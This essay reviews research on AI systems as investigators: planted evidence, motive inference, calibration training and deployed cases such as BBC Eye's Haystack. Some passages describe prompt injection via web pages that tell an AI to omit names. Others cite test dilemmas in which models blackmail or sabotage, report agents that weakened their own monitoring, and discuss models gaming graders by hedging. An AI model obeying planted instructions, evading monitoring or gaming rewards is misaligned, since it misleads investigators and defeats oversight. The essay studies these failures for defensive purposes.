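This check works less well when it leaves the misleading clue unchanged. If the rival copied the firm's advertising tag, every altered version still contains the tag, and the model may blame the firm each time. Developers could also remove the most incriminating clue and see whether anything else supports the attribution.

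Which details are irrelevant is also debatable. Meng and colleagues treat the victim's industry as incidental, but some groups consistently attack banks or energy companies, which makes the choice of victim evidence of who was responsible. An investigator should consider why a detail might matter before discarding it.

Qian planted evidence more directly, by adding one false sentence to each of 45 reports. The table shows how often the two low-cost models went along with it:

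| Added sentence | What the model did | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames an invented organisation | Accepted the organisation | 73% | 96% |
| Links a false vulnerability to the attack | Accepted the vulnerability | 96% | 100% |
| Mentions a false vulnerability but calls it unrelated | Linked it to the attack anyway | 27% | 5% |
| Retracts the true vulnerability | Dropped the true vulnerability | 34% | 76% |

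Accepting a false sentence can be reasonable, since the models had only the altered report and a person with the same report might have believed it too. Dropping a claim after a retraction is often right. The third row is a clearer failure, because the model could read in the sentence itself that the vulnerability was unrelated.

More worryingly, the models were about as confident in the false items as in the true ones, so their confidence didn't help identify the false ones. DeepSeek's average stated confidence in the false items was 98%. Qian didn't run this test on the stronger model in the study, GPT-6.1-Sol, so better models may resist the planted sentence more often. But no model can establish that a report is honest from the report alone. It needs evidence from a source that the person who planted the sentence could not have altered.

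### Repeated reports and hidden instructions

Circular reporting, in which many sources repeat one claim, can also mislead an investigator. Meng and colleagues recommend removing near-identical reports and requiring several publishers before a model makes a confident claim. These steps would catch ten copies of one article, but not ten articles in which different journalists repeat the same blogger's claim in their own words.

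Conflicting reports were the most common problem Meng and colleagues identified for general-purpose models, affecting about 25% of the dataset. They grouped the sources by what each one claimed and told the model to describe the disagreement. The model could choose a side if it gave reasons, or abstain and list the evidence that would settle the matter. The figure fell to about 4% with these and the researchers' other fixes in place.

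A web page can also contain instructions meant for the AI that reads it (prompt injection). In *When the Source Attacks Back*, Dekens (2026) warns other open-source investigators that the instructions might be to leave out a name, treat a source as reliable or stop looking for contradictions. The human investigator may never see them, and the AI's summary can look normal. Dekens gives no measurements, but the concern is reasonable because anyone who expects an investigation can edit their own website.

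Palmieri and colleagues reviewed agent systems and found that researchers had tested them only under benign conditions, where nobody was trying to mislead the systems, so the published accuracy figures offer little reassurance.

Ordinary software can catch some omissions in an AI's summary. If an investigator has saved every page, a program can search the pages for each suspect's name and compare the results with the summary. A name that appears on twelve pages but not in the summary is worth checking. This search doesn't reveal subtler manipulation, such as a model giving too much weight to a false alibi, so a person should read the documents that matter most to an accusation.

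### A simulation in which attackers look alike

Weinberg (2026), in *ARCANE*, used a simulation to test whether an attacker who is hard to identify from one campaign becomes recognisable over several. Organisations can plant decoy documents that send back a signal when a thief opens them, revealing details such as the thief's time zone, connection and tools. Weinberg generated such signals for eight invented state-backed groups with 12 campaigns each. A statistical program, not a language model, summarised each campaign as 24 numbers and compared them with earlier campaigns to estimate which group was responsible.

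An attribution counted as reliable only if the program's confidence reached 85%. Its confidence stayed at roughly 15% to 20% throughout the simulated 18 months, with an overall average of 13.7%. With no evidence, each of the eight groups would get 12.5%. The program named the right group 30.7% of the time, compared with 43.2% for a simpler method that matched each campaign to the groups' average profiles. That difference could be due to chance, but the more elaborate method showed no advantage.

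Weinberg's explanation is that capable attackers behave alike. They hide their connections, change tools often and disguise their location. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of campaigns by the same group had an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for pairs by different groups. Adding more campaigns can't help much if the recorded details barely distinguish the groups.

But similarity is not the whole reason for the low confidence. Suppose a new campaign matches one group perfectly and the other seven not at all. Starting from equal probabilities, one update with Weinberg's formula gives

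0.2375 ÷ (0.2375 + 7 × 0.125) ≈ 21%

for the matching group. A single update therefore can't come close to 85%, however distinctive the attacker is. The program was also right about 31% of the time while stating about 14% confidence on average, which makes it underconfident. The accuracy results are better evidence that the groups were hard to tell apart.

A simulation like this can show that a method fails under known conditions. Weinberg knew who was behind every campaign, and the right answer was always one of eight familiar groups. Real investigators also face attackers nobody has seen before, so if a method does poorly in the simulation, there is little reason to expect it to be reliable in real cases. A simulation also lets the researcher change one thing at a time. When Weinberg made the attackers work harder to hide, accuracy stayed between 21% and 25%.

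Weinberg chose the simulated attackers' habits, using published profiles as a guide, so the simulation can't establish how similar real attackers are. It also doesn't support Weinberg's advice that defenders can use decoys aggressively without worrying that attackers will adapt, because real attackers might adapt in ways the simulation left out, such as learning to recognise the decoys.

### Investigating a campaign without naming anyone

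The forty accounts resemble an influence campaign more than a computer break-in. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI investigator built for such campaigns. It uses DISARM, a public catalogue of manipulation techniques such as "flooding the information space".

The system, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, first surveyed the data without looking for anything suspicious. Then, in each of 14 rounds, it chose a technique from the catalogue, wrote down what the data should look like if someone had used that technique, and ran database queries to check. It could see all its earlier results when choosing what to try next.

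The most useful part came afterwards, when the system split each finding into at most three small claims that could be tested separately. For example, "The accounts were created in a burst and have empty profiles" contains two claims. The system turned each claim into a database query that selected the matching accounts, then compared them with labels showing which accounts belonged to the campaign. A claim passed if it stated an explicit threshold, the result was statistically significant, and the odds ratio was at least 3:

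odds ratio = (campaign accounts that match ÷ campaign accounts that don't) ÷ (other accounts that match ÷ other accounts that don't)

Suppose 60 of 100 campaign accounts have empty profiles, compared with 180 of 900 ordinary accounts. The odds ratio is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (180 ÷ 720) = 6, so the claim passes. But only 60 of the 240 accounts with empty profiles (25%) belong to the campaign. A claim that passes can help narrow a search, but it doesn't justify accusing everyone who fits the description.

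Tseng and colleagues tested the system on two campaigns:

| Campaign | Labelled accounts | Claims that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X attacking the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui | 617 campaign, 157 ordinary | 8 of 42 |
| Telegram comments before Moldova's 2025 election | 584 bots among 30,297 accounts | 16 of 42 |

Of the 84 claims, 60 failed. Some of these may have been accurate descriptions that didn't distinguish campaign accounts from others. But if a report had presented all 84 as evidence of manipulation, most of them would not have supported that conclusion.

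How impressive a result is also depends on the mix of accounts in the dataset. In the X dataset, 80% of all accounts belonged to the campaign, so the 97% rate among accounts created in August 2018 is less decisive than it sounds. The Telegram results are more encouraging because only about 2% of the accounts there were bots, and the system helped find more than 30 likely bots that human investigators had missed. Running the system took about 35 minutes and cost $11.40.

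The system labels techniques but does not name an actor. The links to China and Russia came from earlier work by the platform and by human researchers. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can't separate two bot networks operating at the same time, so it would be weak evidence for choosing between the firm and its rival. They also leave assessing intent to people, although a label such as "flooding the information space" suggests a purpose.

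A new investigation usually has no labels to test against. Investigators could label a random sample of accounts by hand, without seeing the AI's findings, and then run the same tests. Even without labels, splitting findings into small claims lets a reader reject one claim and keep the rest.

### How models guess at motives

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied how models explain ambiguous conduct. In one of their stories, an insurance employee, Stephan, learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Depending on the version, he keeps quiet or tells his company, the regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, 201 people had read the story and written why they thought he acted as he did. Wu and Shi had a small Google model, Gemma 4 12B, complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times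 for each version. Another model then classified the motives in all the answers.

| Who answered | Added sentence | Answers naming a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | None | 8.5–16.3% |
| Gemma | None | 0–1% |
| Gemma | An irrelevant detail | 0–7% |
| Gemma | Stephan has a grudge against the colleagues | 55–93% |

The model almost never suggested malice on its own, but it usually gave malice as the explanation after reading one sentence about a grudge. A grudge is a reason to suspect someone, but it doesn't establish why they acted. Suppose 10% of people who report a colleague want to harm that colleague, and grudges are five times as common among them as among the rest. Learning of a grudge then raises the probability of a harmful motive from 10% to about 36%, which is still less likely than not.

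The percentages in the table show how often the model named a motive, not the probability it assigned to that motive. A model that gave malice a 40% probability might name it every time if it were the leading explanation. People didn't see the version with the grudge, so the experiment can't show whether they would have reacted less strongly. The wording of the sentence also called for a motive, so "we don't know" was never a natural answer.

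The charitable tendency extends beyond one small model. In a similar story, a doctor reports a colleague for false billing, and respondents rate the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale. Four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated the doctor 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than people did on concern for others and 0.1 to 1.7 points lower on intent to harm. This shows that the models start from different assumptions than people do, but not whose assumptions are better, since an invented doctor has no true motive.

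Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma had suspicions it didn't state. They trained simple statistical tools to detect signs of each motive in the model's internal activity, then compared those readings with its stated ratings. For malice and self-interest, the two roughly agreed when the doctor reported the fraud. For duty and concern for others, the stated ratings were well above the internal readings. On this evidence, prompting the model to state its suspicions wouldn't uncover a hidden judgment, and might produce unfounded accusations.

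Models can also judge intent harshly. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested whether small open models, like people, tend to rate harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. The researchers used 80 short scenarios about people who knew what their actions would cause but didn't care, such as a man who released a gadget to meet a deadline. The models rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10, and the test was repeated 283 times for each model.

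Before fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions, the models rated harmful and helpful side effects as about equally intentional. After fine-tuning, all three main models rated the harmful ones as more intentional. Copying the earlier version's internal activity into one critical layer of the fine-tuned model removed the difference. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have introduced most of the bias, at least in these small, now old models.

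The two studies are compatible because Wu and Shi asked about hidden motives for an apparently decent act, while Raimondi and colleagues asked about harm that someone knowingly caused. An AI investigator could make both mistakes in one report, overlooking a political motive because nobody in the file mentions one and writing that the firm "intentionally" influenced the election because it knew the posts might do so.

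Neither study gave a model a full case file or the option to leave the motive open. A better test would use three versions of the same file on the forty accounts: one with a message showing that the firm's director disliked a candidate, one with a client's order to target close districts, and one with neither. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) suggests a useful way to divide the task. The model first proposes intentions that could explain the behaviour, then checks which of them follow from the evidence. The director's dislike should add a possible motive, but only something like the client's order should come close to establishing the motive.

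## Training models to match claims to evidence

Clear instructions and full documents make AI reports less overconfident, but only when someone supplies them. Developers can try to make the model less overconfident by default through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

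Most experiments of this kind reward answers to short factual questions. A report on the forty accounts makes dozens of claims, and there may be no answer key for those about who was behind the accounts and why. A useful training method would have to assess individual claims within a long text and treat an accusation differently from a finding about a video.

### Rewarding honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a method that several later papers build on. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence. It earns one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty for the gap between its confidence and the outcome. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model says so, the expected reward is

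p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer that is 70% likely to be right scores 0.49 on average, and one that is 40% likely scores 0.16. The model therefore does best when it gives the most likely answer and states the actual probability that the answer is correct.

This doesn't work with the logarithmic penalty, another common choice, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. With it, an answer that is right half the time and given with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

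The point awarded for a correct answer is also essential. Tan and colleagues report that a small model trained with the Brier score as its reward was almost perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy on sets of maths problems was below 2%.

The researchers behind *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each need facts from two paragraphs. In equal shares of the questions, they removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs, and surrounded what was left with irrelevant ones. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, maths and science:

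| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, new domains | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| The same, with a prompt to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 34 points | 52.6% | 39 points |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

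The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between how confident the model was and how often it was right. Ordinary training made this gap worse in new domains, and telling the model to think about its uncertainty helped only a little. Changing the reward helped much more, but it lowered accuracy on similar questions by about one point.

The improvement was smaller outside the training domain, where the gap still averaged 21 points, which is large. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. An investigator with that fault might write in one draft that it is 70% sure the firm ran the accounts, and in the next that it is 70% sure the rival did.

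The bigger problem for an investigator is that the program marked answers against the original answer key even when the paragraphs needed to reach them were missing, so a lucky guess earned the full point. The model was learning how often its guesses were right, which is useful for a private list of leads, but it had no reason to learn whether the text it was given supported them. The reward also covers only one short answer at a time and treats a date the same as an accusation.

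### Changes to the method in 2026

Training can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the usual algorithm learns only from the confidence values in the model's own attempts. The algorithm scores a group of attempts at the same question and compares each score with the group's average.

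Suppose a model makes four attempts to name who ran the accounts, each with 95% confidence, and one is right. The right answer scores about 1.00 and each wrong one −0.90, so training reinforces the right name. But it doesn't teach the model to lower its confidence, because all four attempts had the same confidence. If one of the wrong attempts had stated 40%, it would have scored −0.16, and training would have pushed the model towards lower confidence.

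Accuracy and calibration can also conflict during training. This is consistent with the p² result, which describes the best possible outcome, not how training gets there. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) separates the two goals by giving the reasoning and confidence parts of the output different rewards and different updates. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead ties them more closely by also using the confidence that the model expresses while it reasons. Neither method changes what counts as a right answer. For an investigator, separation looks more attractive, since a developer could tighten the rules on accusations without disturbing how the model searches.

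*CalibraRL* (2026) adds a reward for abstaining and applies it to questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. A wrong answer loses at least one point, and more if the model was confident. The reward for abstaining depends on how reliable the model's other attempts at the same question were.

This is closer to what an investigator needs, but it could discourage justified abstentions. In the simulated bank, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually guessed the right record even though the table needed to prove it was missing. Repeated attempts at such a question would probably produce the same correct answer. If abstaining earns less when the other attempts succeed, the training would teach the model to keep guessing. The reward would have to depend on what the documents establish, even when guesses are usually right.

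### Long answers and the people who read them

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) scored whole paragraphs by what a reader could learn from them. They trained Llama 2 7B, which is now very old, in two steps.

First, Llama wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one. If 90% of the drafts named one band as the answer and 5% named another, the merged paragraph expressed roughly those levels of confidence. Llama then learned to imitate the merged paragraphs.

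In the second step, Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. For example, the reward was −0.36 if the reader gave that answer 70%, and −2.30 if the reader gave it 10%. This rewarded Llama for writing paragraphs that gave the reader well-founded expectations.

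Band and colleagues compared this with training the same model to include correct answers. Both human and simulated readers made better calibrated forecasts from the new model's paragraphs, with similar or better accuracy. The new model also stated its confidence more accurately in biographies of 500 people, a task it was not trained on. Software checked each claim in the biographies.

Some of the gain in accuracy came from vaguer claims. In a sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model hedged on his birthplace and employers but called it "certain" that he had a profound impact on Formula 1. An AI investigator reporting on the forty accounts could likewise hedge every checkable fact and express certainty only that the campaign "raised serious concerns". Developers who measure calibration should therefore also count how many specific claims the model still makes.

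Scoring by the reader's beliefs is particularly useful for accusations because it can capture the effect of insinuation. A vague sentence such as "Questions surround the firm's links to the accounts" may leave a simulated reader 70% sure that the firm is guilty, and the reward reflects that belief. But the reward covers only the questions that someone has thought to ask. If the developer asks "Who ran the accounts?" but never "Why?", the model can write anything about motive without affecting its reward.

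### A score for every sentence

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Another model checked the sentence against saved web pages, and the reward was higher when the score was closer to the result of that check. The penalty was logarithmic, so it was about two and a half times as large for a false sentence with a score of 9 as for one with a score of 6.

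The trained versions in this table of results for Llama 3 8B were scoring the sentences of a fixed text. The correlation shows how well the scores separated accurate sentences from inaccurate ones, with 1 being perfect:

| Training | Calibration error, familiar topics | Correlation | Calibration error, biographies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 points | 0.09 | 24.1 points | 0.01 |
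| Imitation of scored examples | 15.2 points | 0.51 | 25.8 points | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 points | 0.57 | 4.2 points | 0.65 |

The first row shows that calibration error alone can mislead. On familiar topics, the untrained model's calibration error was only 6 points, but its scores barely distinguished true sentences from false ones.

Of the methods tested on long texts, this one comes nearest to scoring single claims, but a sentence can contain several. "The firm posted an old video to sway the election" would get one score for the video, the firm and the motive together, and an editor couldn't tell from a score of 6 which claim was doubtful. The fact-checker's results are also on a scale, so a half-right sentence could get the same middling result as a claim that might be entirely true or entirely false.

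Zhang and colleagues chose not to penalise false sentences to which the model gave low scores. They found that this did not reduce accuracy and that answers stayed about the same length. The approach suits an assistant whose user can filter out low-scoring sentences, but not a published report, where "The firm ran the accounts [2/10]" is still an accusation.

### Confidence during the research

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a system that estimates confidence while it gathers evidence. The system splits a topic into sections and search questions. For each question, a model repeatedly reasons, searches and reads, updating a confidence score. The model learned to produce this score through reinforcement learning that covered both accuracy and confidence. GPT-4o planned and wrote the report.

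On a set of difficult search questions, the model's calibration error was 0.34 on a normalised scale, slightly lower than the 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o, both of which are now old models. Its finished reports scored 34 for quality, compared with 49 for the best commercial system in the comparison. Yuan and colleagues measured calibration only on the search questions, so the results don't show whether the confidence attached to claims in the reports was accurate.

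One of their own examples gives reason for doubt. The system was researching the principles of the investor Duan Yongping. After a search returned several short excerpts, its confidence was 3. It then opened one result, found the same sentence it had already seen in the excerpt, and raised its confidence to 8. The sentence may well be right, but reading it twice added no evidence. Circular reporting could raise confidence in an attribution in the same way.

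Tracking confidence by sub-question is still worthwhile. An investigator could keep separate scores for "Is the video old?", "Who ran the accounts?" and "What did they want?" A new payment record would then raise its confidence about who ran the accounts without automatically raising its confidence about what they wanted. The writing stage would have to preserve those scores, since many systems make mistakes when combining notes into a report.

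### Rewards for citations and rubrics

Other methods reward a model for showing its evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents on invented questions whose answers depend on several linked facts. Software breaks each question into small statements about people or things that the agent has to identify. The reward depends on whether the agent identified those people or things, whether the pages it cited support each statement, and whether the supported statements connect to the final answer.

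For the forty accounts, the chain might run from the posts to an advertising account, then to a shell company, and then to the firm. An agent that named the firm without documenting the shell company would lose part of its reward, even if the name was right. This improves on checking only the answer, because it would catch some attributions that rest on unrelated clues. But the ideal result is always a complete chain. An agent trained only on solvable puzzles has had no practice in reporting that a link is missing, and may learn that every link can be found.

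Rubric rewards cover more of what makes a report good. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained DR Tulu, an open research agent, in two stages. It first imitated about 16,000 examples, mostly of GPT-5 searching and answering, and then practised on about 9,000 questions that need long answers.

For about 5,000 of these questions, a language model wrote a list of criteria based on a web search. The other 4,000 or so came from a dataset that already included criteria. A judge model scored each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the reward was the weighted total. During training, the model that wrote the criteria compared the agent's latest reports and added new criteria. Some rewarded useful discoveries, and others penalised tricks such as copying source text word for word to make the citations look precise.

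The agent's average score on four tests of long answers rose from 53.9 after imitation to 65.6 after reinforcement learning, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at the time. It did especially well on ScholarQA-CS2, which tests scientific literature reviews and grades their citations, scoring 88.3 to OpenAI's 79.6.

Singha Roy and colleagues later measured claim smoothing in the same agent's reports. On the four datasets, 59% to 69% of its main claims needed at least a change of scope, comparison or certainty. The agent did worst on the expert-written questions in ScholarQA-CS2, the test on which it had previously done best. They didn't measure smoothing before the agent's rubric training, so the training's effect on it is unknown. Even so, a model can become very good at meeting rubrics and citing sources while overstating most of its conclusions.

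Shao and colleagues' method for selecting criteria might allow this. To keep the list short, they drop a new criterion if every sampled report gets the same mark on it, because such a criterion can't distinguish better reports from worse ones. If all the reports treat the firm's guilt as settled, they would all fail a criterion against doing so, and the method would drop it. Developers could prevent this by making some criteria permanent and by adding at least one report that leaves the question of guilt open.

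Shao and colleagues continued a training run with and without an extra reward for citations, and the results were comparable. They compared only one run, and the rubrics already rewarded much of the same behaviour. Still, the result gives developers no reason to expect that increasing the reward for citations will cure overstatement.

### A proposal: case files in pairs

None of these methods rewards a model for treating findings, attributions and intent claims differently. The design proposed below combines their useful parts, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

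Developers would write investigation files in pairs that differ by one decisive record. The model would see only one file at a time, and would have to write a report on it. These are four versions of the forty-accounts case, in which each of the last three adds or changes something that matters:

| What the file contains | The accounts posted an old video | The firm ran the accounts | The firm did it to sway the election |
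|---|---|---|---|
| The posts, a dated older copy of the video and a shared advertising account | Supported | Open | Open |
| The same, plus payment and login records that tie the firm to all forty accounts | Supported | Supported | Open |
| Those records, plus the client's order and the director's agreement to influence the vote | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The first file, plus records showing that a rival created the advertising account and ran the forty accounts | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted |

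*Beyond Binary Rewards* set a precedent for this by using training questions with missing paragraphs, but here the model would lose points for a guess that the file doesn't support, even if the guess were true.

If the decisive record always makes one file in a pair longer, the model may learn to accuse people whenever a file is long. Developers should add an irrelevant record of similar length to the other file. They also need pairs in which the extra record looks important but doesn't justify a stronger claim, such as a message in which the firm's director insults a candidate. Otherwise the model could learn to strengthen its claim whenever it sees a new document about the firm.

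A grader would first reduce each report to a list of claims, marking each as a finding, an attribution or an intent claim. It would then compare the list with the labels and score it, for example like this:

| What the report does | The file supports the claim | The file leaves the claim open |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts it | +1 | −1 for a finding, −9 for an attribution or intent claim |
| Leaves it open and names the missing evidence | −1 | +1 |

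A contradicted claim would earn a point if the report rejects it and lose nine if the report asserts it. The penalties determine how sure the model should be before it asserts something. If k is the number of points lost for an unsupported assertion, asserting is the better choice when the probability that the file supports the claim is above

(1 + k) ÷ (3 + k)

The threshold is 50% for a finding, where k is 1, and about 83% for an accusation, where k is 9. A more cautious publisher could set k at 19, which raises the threshold to about 91%.

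A model can estimate how likely a claim is even when the evidence doesn't settle it. To train this, developers can write ten versions of the truth behind the same case file, with the firm running the accounts in seven of them. Always answering 70% on that file then gets the best average Brier score. The model can report that the firm probably ran the accounts but that the file doesn't establish it, and the grader can check both parts.

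Models could also learn to disclose their shortcuts. After each report, the model would list the cited pages it hadn't opened, the searches it had skipped and the records it couldn't find. Software could compare this list with the activity log. The reward for an accurate list should be separate from the reward for the report, because deducting points for an admitted shortcut could encourage the model to hide it. The log can show that the model never opened a page, but not that it accepted a suspicious document too readily.

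### Stopping the model from hedging everything

The most likely failure is a model that leaves every accusation open. Suppose half the files support the attribution. A model that always names the firm averages −4 points per file, and one that never does averages 0. Early in training, when the model can't yet distinguish decisive records from irrelevant ones, it scores much better by refusing to name anyone. It may then keep doing so, because naming someone risks losing nine points.

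Scoring the two reports in a pair together would help. The model would get two extra points only if it makes the attribution in the file that supports it and leaves it open in the other:

| Behaviour | File with the record | File without it | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the firm | 1 | −9 | 0 | −8 |
| Never names the firm | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the evidence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

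Training with the bonus only strengthens behaviour that already appears in the model's attempts, so it can't help if none of them follow the evidence. The model should therefore begin by imitating some good reports from both halves of a pair. Although a short imitation stage improved calibration in the maths experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, accuracy in other domains was 44%, compared with 51% without it. A small, varied set of examples would be safer than thousands of reports in one format.

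A subtler failure is a caveat that doesn't change what the reader concludes. "Attribution is always difficult, but the firm ran the accounts" sounds careful but makes the same accusation as it would without the caveat. Simulated readers like the one Band and colleagues used could detect this. One reader would see the report with its caveats, another would see it without them, and both would estimate the probability that the firm was responsible. If they answer 90% and 91%, the caveats barely changed the estimate and should earn no reward. The same test would catch an accusing headline above a cautious text.

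Graders may also reward a careful tone. A judge model could give high marks to a report that uses "may" and "appears" and has a section on limitations, regardless of what the report concludes. Constructed files make grading easier because the developer has already decided what each file supports, so the grader only has to identify what the report claims. Before training starts, the developer should still test the grader on examples where tone and accuracy conflict, such as a cautiously worded report that blames the firm without evidence and a blunt one that includes the sentence "This file does not show who ran the accounts." The grader isn't ready to use if it scores the cautiously worded report higher.

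Some hedging will remain hard to judge. Two competent editors could disagree about whether login records for 38 of the 40 accounts support "the firm ran the accounts". Such files shouldn't go into the first round of training labeled "supported" or "open", because the model would learn one person's taste. They would be more useful later, with the spread of several reviewers' estimates as the target.

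### Whether the training would carry over

A model could learn these files perfectly and still accuse people without evidence in other cases. For instance, it might learn that payment records justify an accusation without learning why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, encountered this problem when they tried to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. These tests give an AI agent the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

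Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits, so the low rate was partly misleading.

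Training worked better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of near-copies, and its situations were much less like the test, yet it reduced misbehaviour by about as much. The model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its written principles, misbehaviour was 19%.

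These experiments tested ethical conduct in older models, and their results may not apply to weighing evidence, but they suggest an easy addition to the paired files. The model could practise advising a human editor on whether a draft goes further than its sources, and explaining why. For the forty accounts, it might tell the editor that the advertising link fits both the firm and a contractor, that only the login records could distinguish between them, and that neither the link nor the records would reveal a motive. A model that learns to give such explanations may be more likely to apply them to a case with no payment records.

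There is some evidence that calibration carries over between topics. Compared with ordinary training, training on two-paragraph questions more than halved the calibration error on unrelated questions, and Zhang and colleagues' sentence scores worked on biographies. But all the questions had known answers, and nobody had planted evidence to mislead the model. The results also don't show whether a model trained to be cautious about facts would be cautious about motives.

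Developers should therefore keep whole domains out of training. A model trained on covert accounts and company fraud could be tested on cyberattacks, chemical weapons and forged documents. The decisive evidence in the test should also be of an unfamiliar kind, such as a soldier's testimony or corrosion in a gas cylinder. Developers should report unsupported accusations and needless hedges separately for attribution and intent claims. They should also compare the trained model with the untrained one given full documents and good instructions, since those alone removed more than half of the smoothing in two models. Training may not be worth its cost if it doesn't improve on that result.

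The test also needs to be large. If a model makes no unsupported accusations in 100 independent files where the evidence is missing, its true rate of making them could still be about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 such files without a failure. That result would apply only to the kinds of case in the test, and the developer would need to repeat the test after every significant change to the model or its search tools.

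## AI investigators in use

AI systems already help journalists, police and companies work out who did something. The cases below, from 2025 and 2026, vary in how much the AI did. BBC Eye's system gathered and sorted evidence for reporters, chatbots named suspects without anyone checking, and a face-recognition program gave police a lead that they treated as conclusive.

| Case | Established facts | Who got the blame | Claimed intent | Gap in the evidence |
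|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC Eye's study of Russian nationalists | What the groups posted | Mainly one group, Russkaya Obshina | A campaign against migrants | No published error rate for the AI's labels |
| Chatbots after a shooting in Utah | A gunman had killed Charlie Kirk | Two uninvolved men | Hints of a political motive | Officials had not named a suspect |
| Arrest in Jacksonville, Florida | A police sting had an unidentified suspect | An innocent father | Soliciting a child | Police relied on a face match |
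| Anthropic's espionage report | Attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Espionage | No public evidence of the link to a state |
| OpenAI's report on two agents | The agents weakened their own monitoring | The agents | None | None on intent, which OpenAI left open |

### BBC Eye and ten thousand Russian posts

BBC Eye, the BBC's international investigations team, built a system called Haystack to study nationalist vigilante groups in Russia, where reporting on the ground is difficult. Members of the team describe it in the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*. Haystack collected 10,000 social media posts from more than ten groups and made 55,000 assessments of them, looking for things like nationalist ideology, raids on migrants and expressions of violence.

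Haystack divides the work among several agents. One fetches posts, another assesses their text and images, and another turns a reporter's plain-language question, such as how many posts mention raids on work sites, into a database query. A supervisor agent passes each request to the right agent and asks the reporter to clarify anything unclear.

The team considered letting the agents collect, assess and analyse posts from a single complex prompt, but found that they guessed and strayed less when a reporter gave instructions at every stage, including which posts to assess and how many. Reporters also chose the groups, worded the questions, read the reasons the model gave for its labels and adjusted the prompts. Haystack found hundreds of leads that the team might have missed, and people checked the evidence by hand. Russian experts on the team confirmed the meaning of slang that the system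 had picked up, such as "visiting specialist" for a migrant worker.

At first, reporters asked the model to label each post on a scale that included "definitely", "probably" and "probably not". They got more precise leads when they allowed only "yes", "no" and "not sure". Intelligence analysts use a seven-step scale. Three steps are enough for deciding which posts a person should read, but would be too few for a published claim about who was responsible.

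The account gives no error rate, although the team continually checked the system's output. That matters more for the totals than for the individual leads. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 posts describe a raid, and the model finds 90% of them but also wrongly labels 3% of the other posts:

- correct "yes" labels: 500 × 0.90 = 450
- wrong "yes" labels: 9,500 × 0.03 = 285
- total reported: 735

A reporter who opens all 735 posts will discard the 285 mistakes. But anyone who uses the database to count posts about raids will get 735, which is 47% too high. Checking the "yes" labels also can't reveal the 50 posts the model missed, so someone has to read a random sample of the posts labelled "no".

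With Haystack's help, the team found that Russkaya Obshina "appeared to have" the largest presence on the ground, with patrols in many towns and raids on workplaces, shops and hostels. The hedge is appropriate because posts show what a group says it does, so a group that posts or boasts more may look more active than it is. The ranking could also be wrong if the model was more accurate at interpreting one group's slang than another's.

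The most serious accusations came from people rather than AI. Before using Haystack, BBC Eye had reported that Russkaya Obshina was running a nationwide campaign together with the Russian authorities. It had also seen financial documents suggesting that foundations run by figures close to the Kremlin had funded the group. Russkaya Obshina rejected the funding claim, according to GIJN's *Building a Multi-Agent AI System*, a republished version of the account. The broader investigation included more than a dozen interviews with current and former members of the group, migrants, other people the group had targeted, and experts.

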